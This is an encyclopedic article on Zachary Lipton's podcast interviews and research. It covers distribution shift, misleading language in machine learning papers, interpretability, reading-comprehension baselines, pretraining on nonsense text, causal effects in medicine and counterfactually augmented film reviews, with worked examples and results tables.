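# Zachary Lipton's podcast interviews on machine learning rigor, hype and healthcare AI

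## Who Lipton is, and what the interviews are

Zachary Chase Lipton is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task as it receives more data. He is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Chief Technology Officer and Chief Scientist of Abridge, a company whose software drafts medical notes from recorded visits. Carnegie Mellon's profile of him still listed both posts in July 2026. Before he joined Abridge's management, he was known partly as a critic of his own field. He founded the blog *Approximately Correct* and co-wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", a paper on careless habits in research writing. Since 2019 he has given long interviews, mostly on podcasts, about research standards, hype, fairness and medicine.

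### From jazz to machine learning

Lipton grew up in a suburb of New York and first wanted to play jazz. He recalled in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024) that the saxophonist Branford Marsalis, who lived in the same town, taught him for free and without flattery. Marsalis used to scold young players who raced through John Coltrane's "Giant Steps", a piece known for its hard chord changes, before they had learned to play the blues. Lipton traces some of his preference for the heart of a problem over flashy technique to those lessons.

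He studied mathematics and economics at Columbia, played music in the city at night and, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Chase Lipton*, graduated in 2007. For some years he mostly played music, until illness interrupted him. He told Raymond Hawkins, who hosts a podcast for Compass Datacenters, that he decided to do a doctorate before he had chosen a subject. A visit to a friend at UC Santa Cruz, with its ocean view and fresh produce, was a large part of the reason. He broke his lease in New York, drove to California and applied to study computer science, although he had hardly programmed for seven years. UC San Diego admitted him, and he finished his doctorate there in 2017.

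Lipton entered the field at a lucky time, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was displacing older methods. In Weights & Biases' *The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*, he called this "a really great leveling event" because a newcomer with nothing invested in the older mathematics could reach the front of a subfield in two or three years. His first project was to tag medical articles with subject labels from a list of about 27,000. He then worked with Dave Kale on hospital records, training a neural network to recognise diagnoses from the measurements of patients in intensive care. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network for sequences that had so far succeeded mainly on language. A machine records heart rate continuously, a doctor notes a coma score once an hour, and a blood result may arrive once a day or never, so whatever time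 step they chose, some windows held many readings and others none.

Lipton has explained his motives differently over time. In 2021 he described his illness as an interruption and said he chose his field late. In 2024, as an executive of a medical company, he said his whole career in machine learning came from having been a patient whom doctors did not know how to help. The later account is much tidier, but the two are compatible, and in 2020 he had already named his health as a lasting motive for his medical work.

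### Adviser, executive, "co-founder"

Abridge was founded in 2018, and its chief executive, Shiv Rao, is a practising cardiologist. Abridge (2023) announced Lipton as its first Chief Scientific Officer in February 2023. Rao described him as "a long-time advisor and academic collaborator" whom he had met five years earlier. By March 2024 Lipton was running technology as well as science.

Since 2025 the company has also called him a co-founder, for instance in Abridge's *Barrchives Podcast* (2025). Polevikov and Koshykov (2026), in *Interview with Shiv Rao, CEO of Abridge*, likewise write that Rao founded the company with Lipton, whom he had once funded through a machine learning programme at the hospital group UPMC. But Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, counts Rao as the only founding member left on the executive team in March 2025, when Lipton was already on it. In 2024 Lipton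 himself called Rao "our founder" and said that Rao had approached him around the time of the founding. Lipton probably advised Abridge from near the start, took a management post in 2023 and was called a co-founder only later.

The interviews can't be sorted neatly into those Lipton gave as an independent professor and those he gave as a company representative, because by Rao's account he was already advising Abridge when he criticised medical AI in 2019 and 2020. The biography in Carnegie Council's *Zachary Lipton* also lists a post as visiting scientist at Amazon AI. From 2023, though, Abridge was his employer and its product was usually the subject of the interviews.

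### The interviews and their records

Four conversations have full public transcripts. Three are the podcasts with Hawkins, with Jon Krohn of Super Data Science, and with Lukas Biewald in Gradient Dissent's *The Medical Machine Learning Landscape* (2020). The fourth is a panel with the researchers Kristian Lum and Deborah Raji. The Carnegie Council published it in English under a Spanish title, *Los límites técnicos de la ética de la IA* (2020).

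Little of the other interviews is available in writing. Sam Charrington interviewed Lipton three times on his podcast TWIML, for *“Fairwashing” and the Folly of ML Solutionism* (2019), *AI Rewind 2019* (2019) and *AI Rewind 2021* (2022), and published a summary of each, with reading lists for the last two. Daniel Bashir wrote a timed outline for The Gradient's *Where Machine Learning Falls Short* (2022). Amplify Partners, the venture firm behind the Barrchives podcast, printed three quoted passages in *How Abridge Uses AI to Help Doctors Spend More Time With Patients* (2025). There is only a description of Building With AI's *How Abridge Scaled to a $5.3B Valuation*, and only one quotation each from Abridge's *OpenAI Podcast* (2025), Bloomberg Intelligence's *Abridge Moving AI From Scribing to Clinical Workflows* and Abridge's *The Beat Interview With Zack Lipton*.

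| Date | Programme and host | Subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2019 | TWIML 285, Sam Charrington | Medical machine learning, "fairwashing" | Summary |
| 30 December 2019 | TWIML 334, Sam Charrington | The year's research | Summary, reading list |
| 17 September 2020 | Gradient Dissent, Lukas Biewald | Medical machine learning, bias, fairness | Full transcript |
| 17 December 2020 | Carnegie Council panel, Arthur Holland Michel | Technical limits of AI ethics | Full transcript |
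| 23 February 2021 (recorded) | Not Your Father's Data Center, from Compass Datacenters, Raymond Hawkins | AI and machine learning as terms, ethics | Full transcript |
| 27 January 2022 | TWIML 556, Sam Charrington | The year's research, peer review | Summary, reading list |
| 13 October 2022 | The Gradient 45, Daniel Bashir | Research standards, causal claims, fairness | Timed outline |
| 26 March 2024 | Super Data Science Podcast 769, Jon Krohn | Abridge, research and product | Full transcript |
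| 14 May 2025 | Barrchives, from Amplify Partners | Medical speech recognition, evaluation | Summary, three quoted passages |
| 2025 | Building With AI | Abridge's growth | Description |
| October 2025 (posted) | OpenAI Podcast, via Abridge | AI during the doctor's visit | One quotation |
| Undated, late 2025 or 2026 | Vanguards of Health Care, from Bloomberg Intelligence, Jonathan Palmer | From note-taking to billing and care decisions | Description, one quotation |
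| Undated | The Beat, via Abridge | Hospital and emergency notes | One quotation, video |

A list of topics shows only what came up in an interview. One line in The Gradient's outline reads "domain-adversarial networks don't solve distribution shift". That may well be Lipton's opinion, but the outline does not give his reasons or caveats. His papers and talk abstracts are better evidence of what he argued in those years.

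The transcripts also contain errors. The Weights & Biases transcript, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, has "idea assumption" where Lipton must have said "IID assumption", short for independent and identically distributed. It also attributes to Biewald one of Lipton's answers, about being nervous when paying crowd workers for an untried experiment. The Compass Datacenters transcript has "higher profitability" for "higher probability", and the "login factor" in the Super Data Science Podcast transcript is almost certainly a "log n factor". Anyone who knows the mathematics can correct these wrong words, but a wrong speaker label is easier to miss. In conversation, Lipton also exaggerates for effect, and more than once he takes back a statement a few seconds after making it.

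The bigger weakness is that three of the four full transcripts come from the six months between September 2020 and February 2021. Only one comes from his time as an executive, and Abridge, an investor or a broadcaster chose the other quotations from the later years. His views as a critic are therefore much better documented than his views as a builder. His claims about the quality of Abridge's product need outside evidence because he has an interest in selling it.

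### Supervised learning, the held-out test set and distribution shift

In the earlier interviews, Lipton mostly criticises supervised learning, which fits a model to examples of inputs paired with known outputs so that it can predict the output for a new input. At the Carnegie Council panel, he compared it to a school science lesson in which pupils take measurements and draw a curve through them. He also gave the example of a model that predicts coronavirus from a cough. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

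A clinic has records of 10,000 people. The input is whether a person coughs, and the output is whether a test found the virus. Fifty people have the virus, and 25 of them cough. Of the 9,950 who don't have it, 5 percent, or about 498, cough. So 25 of the 523 people who cough, or 4.8 percent, are infected, and a model that fits these records well will give a coughing patient a risk of about 5 percent.

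To check the model, the clinic fits it to 8,000 of the records, chosen at random. The other 2,000 are the held-out test set, used only to measure how well the model predicts. Because both groups come from the same records, the risk among coughing people in the test set should also be near 5 percent, allowing for chance, and the model passes the check.

Then the virus spreads to 500 people in 10,000. Half of the infected still cough, as do 5 percent of everyone else. But now 250 infected people and 475 uninfected people cough, so a coughing patient has a 34 percent chance of being infected. The model still predicts 5 percent. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, and testing on the old test set could not have revealed it.

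Lipton says the clinic can correct for the shift without testing everyone again if it knows what has stayed the same. Suppose it assumes that infected and uninfected people each cough at the same rate as before. If *p* is the new share of infected people, the share who cough must be 0.5*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). The clinic counts 725 people coughing in 10,000, or 0.0725, so *p* is 0.05, which is correct. Suppose it assumes instead, as Lipton says people often do, that the risk of infection for a person with a given symptom has not changed. It then applies the old risks, 4.8 percent for the 725 who cough and 0.26 percent for the 9,275 who do not, and concludes that about 59 people are infected, when the true number is 500. The clinic cannot tell which assumption to make from the number of people coughing. It needs knowledge of the disease or some fresh test results. Lipton holds that the problem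 has no solution if anything may change in any way.

He thinks deep learning researchers are badly placed to see this because they usually try things and keep whatever scores well on held-out data. That works when the data in use resemble the test set. At the panel, he argued that the relevant sample size for distribution shift is the number of different shifts a researcher has observed, and that people were trying endless methods on about three data sets. As an example, he told Biewald that speech recognition researchers reported human-level accuracy on test sets split off at random from the training recordings, while anyone who used the products could tell they were nowhere near it.

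### The name "Approximately Correct"

Lipton's blog and his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon share a name that began as a pun. In learning theory, "probably approximately correct" describes a kind of guarantee. A learner sees *n* examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and picks from a set of *H* candidate models the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of this model on new examples is within ε of the best that any model in the set could achieve. The δ is the "probably" and the ε is the "approximately". It is enough to have

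*n* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2*H*/δ).

With 1,000 candidates and both tolerances at 5 percent, that comes to about 8,500 examples. Even with the guarantee, the best candidate may still be poor, and the guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes, as it did for the clinic.

The second meaning matters more to him. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he explained that a machine learning problem, as researchers write it down, only approximates what people need. The need might be to end burnout among doctors, and a narrower version is to help them write accurate notes faster. In a research paper, this often shrinks to a collection of transcripts and notes, and a model that must score well on a held-out test set by ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. A model could score well and still leave out much of what a doctor cares about. Lipton had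 already made this complaint in the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Fairness & Interpretability in Machine Learning and the Dangers of Solutionism*. Besides the drift of real data away from the training data, he listed training targets that are weak stand-ins for the real goal, error rates that seldom measure what matters, and a framework that ignores interventions even though predictions usually drive decisions.

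When Hawkins asked about the name in 2021, Lipton gave a third meaning, which had to do with writing. He started the blog around the time he was working at Microsoft Research, partly because it annoyed him that people explaining science to the public rarely set out honestly what researchers knew, what they did not know, and what exactly was uncertain.

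## Unclear language and weak evidence in AI research and the press

Lipton criticized vague science writing by researchers as well as journalists. In July 2018, he and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, criticized their own field in a paper for a debate workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four faults that they thought were spreading. They preferred examples from their own work and from researchers they admired, to spare students, who could not easily answer back.

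### Four faults in research papers

Researchers often present a guess as if it were an explanation. Batch normalization is a popular technique that rescales the values passing between the layers of a neural network. Its inventors wrote that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those values during training. But they never said how to measure the change, and there are many ways to do so, so the claim is too vague to be true or false. Later work suggested that the technique helps for some other reason, but other researchers still repeated the explanation as fact. Steinhardt admits that he did something similar when he attributed some results to a lack of "coverage", a term he never defined. He and Lipton don't object to guessing, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for keeping its speculation about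 a link to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

A paper can also report a real gain but credit the wrong cause. Authors often propose several changes at once, perhaps because reviewers reward novelty. They then skip the ablation study, in which they would remove the changes one by one to find out which matter. Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements that researchers had attributed to new network designs, and found that the improvements came from better tuning of the settings chosen before training. With equal tuning, the plain LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, beat the newer designs.

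Lipton and Steinhardt took the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer to describe the misuse of mathematics. It means mixing formulas and prose so loosely that each hides the weakness of the other. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper of his needed more equations. The colleague was describing what impresses reviewers, not recommending the practice. The paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, included a theorem that it converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also the global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with Adam's main use. The proof also later turned out to be wrong, though Adam still works well.

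In interviews, Lipton criticizes misused language more often than any other fault. Names such as "thought vectors" and "consciousness prior" imply a claim that nobody has argued for. Other terms had an exact meaning before people began using them loosely. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same. The clinic in the coronavirus example assumed this when it supposed that a coughing patient's risk had not changed. The batch normalization paper used the term for any change in a model's inputs, and by 2018 that paper was the first reference Google Scholar listed for "covariate shift". Lipton also criticizes the use of "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that combine several meanings, such as "bias" or "interpretability".

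These examples prove that the faults occur, even in very influential papers, but not how common they are or whether they are becoming more common, since nobody counted. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge this and label their section on causes as speculation. They suspect the causes are complacency after success, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards from the press and investors. Lipton adds, from his own dealings with investors, that press coverage of a start-up's research sometimes attracts them.

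Several colleagues who read drafts objected that a field may learn more by moving fast, even if the work is messy. The breakthrough paper on classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, proposed several techniques without ablation studies, and some of them later proved unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those studies would probably have been a mistake. Strict standards might also keep out odd, original ideas, and in economics they can hold up a single paper for years. Perhaps some people should invent techniques and let others work out why they succeed.

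Lipton and Steinhardt grant these objections some weight. They reply that the standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that an author who can't share a good idea without breaking them should break them. They also say the field's success produced its loose culture, rather than the reverse, in response to those who say one can't argue with success. Many of the papers behind deep learning, they point out, were careful experiments. Their claim that the standards take little extra work is weakest where training is most expensive, because an ablation usually requires training the system again, which they concede can be impractical.

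### Two meanings of "generalization"

"Generalization" is on their list of suitcase words, and Lipton analysed it again in the 2020 Weights & Biases interview. A model generalises in one sense if it predicts well on new examples from the same source as its training data, and in another if it still predicts well after conditions change. Lipton suggested calling these "interpolation" and "extrapolation". The clinic's model interpolated well but failed to extrapolate, so someone who reported only that it "generalises well" would have misled the clinic without saying anything false.

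His complaint about "human-level" speech recognition is based on this confusion. "Troubling Trends" makes the same objection to a claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification, because dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes, while the classifier only had to do well on data like its training data. Lipton told Biewald that a comparison with doctors can also leave out the hard part of the job. For example, a model may match the doctor at diagnosing Lyme disease from a record that already contains a positive Lyme test, but the hard part was deciding to order the test.

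### Reading comprehension without the reading

"Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but by 2018 the term meant scoring well on particular data sets of passages, questions and answers. In an interview summarised in Natarajan's *Your AI versus my AI*, Lipton objected that the name suggests a machine that understands what it is doing. He preferred the duller "passage-based question-answering".

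In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested whether the data sets required reading at all. For a passage-only version, they shuffled the questions, so that each passage kept its right answer but came with an unrelated question. For a question-only version, they scrambled the passages. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they put the possible answers at random places in gibberish. Then they trained existing models on the altered data. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

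| Data set | Model | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 3 | Memory network | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Gated attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What, strict version | Gated attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Gated attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
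| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The worst results came from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models given only the passage scored above 50 percent on 14 of the tasks. On task 18, a model given only the question scored 91 percent, compared with 93 percent when given both. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. A memory network predicted verbs and prepositions slightly better without the story. But the stronger gated attention reader scored 24 points higher on names with the story than without it, so the memory network's result partly reflects a weak model rather than an easy data set.

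CNN and SQuAD came out well. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous labels, which stops a model from using what it has learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models did use such knowledge on Who-did-What. SQuAD's low question-only score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has to copy its answer from the passage can hardly answer without it. The experiment shows that a model could score high on some of these tests without using both the passage and the question, but not how any particular model got its score when it had both.

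Kaushik and Lipton recommend that every new data set come with such baselines. They worry that authors have a reason to leave them out, since a data set looks better without them.

### Pretraining on nonsense

The Gradient's outline of its 2022 interview lists "Faults in the QA model literature" and pretraining on nonsense words. It links to the reading-comprehension paper and a paper on pretraining, but it doesn't include what Lipton said about either.

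Pretraining means training a language model on a large body of general text before fitting it to a particular task. It helps a great deal, and the usual explanation is that the model carries over knowledge of language. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) tested this explanation in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* They made a vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings (aaa, baa, caa and so on) and drew from it at random to make sentences of 5 to 15 words. The resulting documents had no grammar or meaning. They devised 21 simple exercises, such as copying the first sentence or finding the largest number, and combined them to create 100,000 pairs of nonsense documents and "summaries". They pretrained a small version of Google's T5 model on these pairs, trained it further on four real summarisation tasks, and scored its summaries with ROUGE.

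| Task | No pretraining | Nonsense | Same exercises, Wikipedia text | Standard T5 | Share of T5's gain from nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 86% |
| Rotowire basketball reports | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 105% |
| XSum news | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 38% |

On the first two tasks, which call for long summaries, pretraining on nonsense produced on average 95 percent of the gain from standard pretraining. On the other two, where summaries run to about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), it produced 37 percent. The abstract's statement that nonsense can "nearly match" real text therefore fits the long summaries much better than the short ones. The model was also small, and the researchers used only 10,000 training examples for the two news tasks to make the effect of pretraining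 easier to see.

A good part of the benefit probably came from practice in copying, which is very useful for summarising news. In one further test, the model had to put shuffled sentences back in order and write them out, an exercise taken from earlier research. Pretraining on this exercise alone gave a score of 28.6 on CNN/Daily Mail. When the model had to give only the order, as a list of numbers, the score fell to 7.2, lower than with no pretraining. Krishna and colleagues conclude that pretraining may help mainly by giving the later training a better starting point. Practice in copying is arguably a kind of transfer too, but it isn't knowledge of language, and the two explanations predicted the same scores until somebody tried pretraining on nonsense.

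### What people mean by "interpretability"

Lipton's best-known attack on a single word came earlier. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what that meant. He argued that people ask for interpretability when a good score on the test set does not settle everything they care about, and that they care about quite different things:

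- Trust may mean confidence that the model is accurate, in which case a good test would do. It may also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters whether the model fails on cases that people get right.
- Scientists hope that a model will suggest causes, as when a regression shows that smokers get more lung cancer, which they can then test by experiment.
- Users want to know whether a model will survive new conditions. One model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used it to decide who needed care would have removed the reason for the low risk.
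- Someone making a decision may want more information than a bare answer, such as similar past cases.
- People affected by a decision want to check that it was fair and to contest it if it was not.

A simple model may provide none of these. Many researchers hold that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable and that neural networks are not. Lipton replied that nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of inputs at once, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a huge decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead. He mentioned that the weight for flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model includes, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

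In a hypothetical population, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated against flu. Among the old, 10 percent of the vaccinated and 20 percent of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 2 percent and 4 percent. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, but because most of the vaccinated are old, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. In a linear model that ignores age, the weight on vaccination is therefore plus 1.2 percentage points, while in one that includes age it is minus 6. Both weights are easy to read, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that the vaccine does harm.

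One clear advantage of linear models is that mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. But they often need elaborate hand-made inputs to match a neural network, and those inputs can be hard to understand themselves. When a second model learns to produce plausible reasons for a decision afterwards, those reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to cover discrimination. Lipton says that people who call a model interpretable should specify which kind of interpretability they mean and give evidence that the model has it.

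*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) classes the paper as "structural idealism" because it treats interpretations as "pragmatic constructions serving human purposes" and not as a view of something that exists independently in the network. This fits Lipton's account of why people ask for interpretations, but it fits less well with his statement that a researcher can show directly whether a model is transparent, which makes transparency a fact about the model.

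### From "machine learning" back to "AI"

When Hawkins asked Lipton in 2021 how artificial intelligence differs from machine learning, he answered partly with history, according to the Compass Datacenters transcript. In his account, researchers who built systems out of logic adopted the name "artificial intelligence", while machine learning grew out of a rival school, the cyberneticists. After overpromising had damaged AI's reputation, researchers who fitted statistical models to data called their work machine learning, and the new name reflected a real change of method. When companies returned to the name "AI" in the 2010s, they were still doing machine learning. Lipton called the new label "marketing fluff" and compared it to physicists announcing, once physics became fashionable, that they were now doing "schmhysics".

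Lipton accepts "AI" as a broad name for getting computers to do what people until recently thought required human intelligence. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was AI in this sense, although it learned nothing from data. It bothers him when people use the word to suggest progress. He told Natarajan that AI start-ups choose web addresses ending in ".ai" rather than ".ml" because the name affects how investors value them.

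Lipton now sells such technology himself. Bloomberg Intelligence promotes its interview with him using a prediction that 2026 is "the year of fundamental, agentic transformation of the workflow". "Agentic" describes software that carries out a series of steps on its own. This is the kind of phrase Lipton used to criticize, though one sentence picked for publicity is weak evidence of how he talks now.

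### The press

As a doctoral student, Lipton wrote for the data science site KDnuggets and noticed that his articles on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as his others. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, published on Approximately Correct, he argued that strong interest from readers who could not judge what they were reading had made room for impostors. He complained of "AI influencers" with no record in the field and of reporters who overstated how much neural networks resemble brains or confused real technology with fiction. People who learned what he did for a living kept asking him about the Singularity, which he called "quasi-religious".

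Lipton made the argument at a conference in September 2018. "Policymakers don't read the scientific literature," he said, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018), "but they do read the clickbait that goes around." Lipton and Steinhardt cited as an example a European Parliament report that considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware". They partly blamed researchers for describing AI in human terms in their papers. Lipton also told Natarajan that companies now use their own blogs to get stories to the press before any reviewer has seen the work.

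TechTarget's *Current state of AI is poorly understood by the public* agreed with Lipton's 2018 talk about the hype, but took him to mean that only experts should lead the discussion and objected to that. The objection is fair in that non-experts can judge how a system is used. Someone denied credit by a model can have a grievance without knowing how to train one, and experts built the Google photo tool that labelled a Black user and his friend as gorillas. But the objection doesn't answer Lipton's point that reporters should describe accurately how systems work. The column also declares that the technology is "never going to think for itself, reason or possess genuine emotion", a prediction no more careful about uncertainty than the headlines it attacks.

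Lipton's evidence about the press comes from examples of bad coverage and his experience as a writer, not from a survey. He criticised talk of "utopia or doomsday", but does not appear to have said in any interview whether AI threatens human survival.

### What a model knows and what it can do

At the 2020 Carnegie Council panel, the moderator called training data a model's "worldview". Lipton replied that the data may reflect the worldview of whoever collected them, as Kristian Lum had said earlier, but the model has no beliefs. "It doesn't know that the world exists," he said. Deborah Raji added a practical reason to avoid such talk. Engineers who think of a model almost as a child expect it to be responsible, and then feel less responsible themselves for choices such as where to get the data.

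Lipton was describing the systems then in use, most of which fitted a curve to labelled examples. He also made claims about machines' abilities, which are easy to confuse with his remark about knowledge. He told Natarajan that a person recognises a rainbow-coloured dog as a dog, and can think through how the world would react to a new policy, while machines "still cannot" answer such questions. That claim is out of date, since the general-purpose models of 2026 handle both.

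The success of current models does not settle whether they know that the world exists, because "know" is also a suitcase word and Lipton never said what would count as knowing. If it means correctly answering questions about the world, including unfamiliar ones, current models know a great deal, but if it means having experiences or beliefs, better answers alone can't show whether they know anything. The "curve-fitting" argument has a similar weakness, since the term describes how a model learns and sets no obvious limit on what it can learn to do.

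TWIML's notes on its January 2022 interview with Lipton mention a "recent slowdown in innovation in the field". The phrase is TWIML's, and it is unclear from the notes whether Lipton agreed, or whether "innovation" meant new ideas or improvements in what AI systems could do. As a forecast of AI capabilities, it would have been badly wrong. A shortage of new ideas is harder to judge, because researchers can make systems much more capable by improving and scaling up existing methods.

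## Why a good prediction is not yet a good or fair decision

Lipton's other main argument from 2020 applies even to a model that predicts very well. When the moderator of the Carnegie Council panel asked him to suppose that the training data had no flaws, Lipton answered that people would still have to get from a prediction to a decision. A weather forecaster can ignore this step because a forecast doesn't change the weather. But a hospital, a bank or a video service makes predictions in order to act on them, and Lipton said that often little more than "spit and mud" connects the prediction to the action.

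His main example was a recommender, the software that chooses which films a service such as Netflix shows each customer. Netflix knows what its customers clicked on and can train a model to predict the next click. But customers could only click on films that the previous recommender had shown them, so the records reflect what it showed as well as what customers like. The records also don't show whether customers benefit from being offered whatever they are most likely to click on. Lipton mentioned an appalling case in which YouTube's system had assembled playlists of videos of naked children for paedophiles, because people who watched one such video did tend to watch others.

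Decisions also change later data. If a police department sends officers wherever a model predicts crime, they will find more crime there, and the next model will learn from their reports.

### Association and causal effect

In medicine, confusing a prediction with a treatment's effect can reverse the conclusion. Lipton complained in the Weights & Biases interview that researchers estimate how likely patients who had a treatment are to die, then write as if they had measured the treatment's effect. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

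A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same infection, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death from 40 to 30 percent in severe cases, and from 4 to 3 percent in mild ones. Of the 500 patients who get it, 123 die, compared with 56 of the 500 who don't. A model fitted to these records will correctly predict that patients on the drug are more than twice as likely to die, and the prediction will hold as long as the doctors prescribe the same way. But withdrawing the drug because of this prediction would raise deaths from 179 to 220, while giving it to everyone would lower them to 165.

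The model has found an association, but the hospital needs to know the causal effect, which is the difference that giving the drug makes. The hospital could find this by comparing patients who were equally ill, but not if doctors had judged severity by something they never wrote down, such as how a patient looked. More records of the same kind would not help. Lipton raised this objection to research that uses old records of sepsis treatment to estimate how patients would have done under a different treatment policy. He saw a huge gap between what people said about such work and what they could put into practice, though he added that these may be the most important problems to work on.

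### When recognition is enough

Some medical tasks avoid the problem. Lipton's strongest example was diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that a model can detect in photographs of the back of the eye. A doctor who was certain of the diagnosis would know what to do, so a more accurate diagnosis is enough to improve the decision. The images also look much the same over time. He expected such models to reach clinics, if only to prompt a second opinion when the doctor and the model disagreed, but he said he had not kept up with the trials.

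He also praised a paper from Uganda on diagnosing malaria, tuberculosis and intestinal parasites from microscope images. Africa had more microscopes than technicians, because equipment is easier to donate than trained staff. Health services could also send every clinic the same microscope and phone camera, which would remove one common source of distribution shift. As he remembered it, a simple network reached about 99 percent accuracy.

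Diagnosis as a whole is harder because somebody must first decide what to measure, as in his Lyme disease example. A doctor can't run every test on every patient, so Lipton's laboratory was studying problems in which an algorithm has a limited budget and must choose what to find out. He criticised his own early work on the same grounds. The network he built with Dave Kale recognised the diagnoses of intensive-care patients, but the doctors already knew many of them. He thought a list of the ten most likely diagnoses might remind a doctor in an emergency to consider one of them, but he would not claim that the model was useful as it stood.

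### Horror, romance and spurious patterns

Lipton also used causal thinking to define a spurious pattern as a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it the right answer. Photographs of seagulls often show a beach, but the beach does not make the bird a seagull. Standard statistical learning cannot draw this distinction, because the beach and the beak both help to predict the label. Lipton's test is to imagine changing one thing and ask whether the answer would change. If a bank lent money to everyone who wore oxfords and nobody who wore sneakers, applicants would change their shoes but would be no better able to repay.

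Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, turned this test into an experiment. They took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to reverse the verdict. The workers had to keep the review coherent and change only what was necessary. One changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". The researchers accepted 2,440 of the rewrites, and used 1,707 pairs of original and rewritten reviews for training and 488 for testing.

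A simple linear model fitted to the original reviews gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one. Lipton told Biewald that both weights changed sign when the model was trained only on the rewritten reviews, because the workers had reversed the verdict without changing the genre. When the researchers combined the two sets, the weights roughly cancelled. Suppose 100 original reviews mention horror and 70 of them are negative. The rewritten versions are then 70 positive and 30 negative, so the combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that mention horror, and the word no longer helps predict the verdict.

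Biewald objected that romances may be better than horror films. Lipton granted that the public seems to think so, but said this could change. When a director such as Jordan Peele starts making great horror films, the model wrongly rates them as bad.

The table shows the percentage of reviews or posts that three models classified correctly. Each model learned from 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half rewritten versions. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model, the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that reads text in both directions, and BERT is a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text.

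| Test data | SVM, originals | SVM, both | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, both | BERT, originals | BERT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Rewritten film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

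The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence than the larger gains on the rewritten film reviews, because the workers neither wrote nor edited that text. Workers from the same pool wrote the rewritten test reviews, and BERT could tell a rewritten review from an original 77 percent of the time. Across five models and the three outside sources, training on the combined data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the ELMo model, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews. Lipton called the result suggestive and said that it had not been guaranteed.

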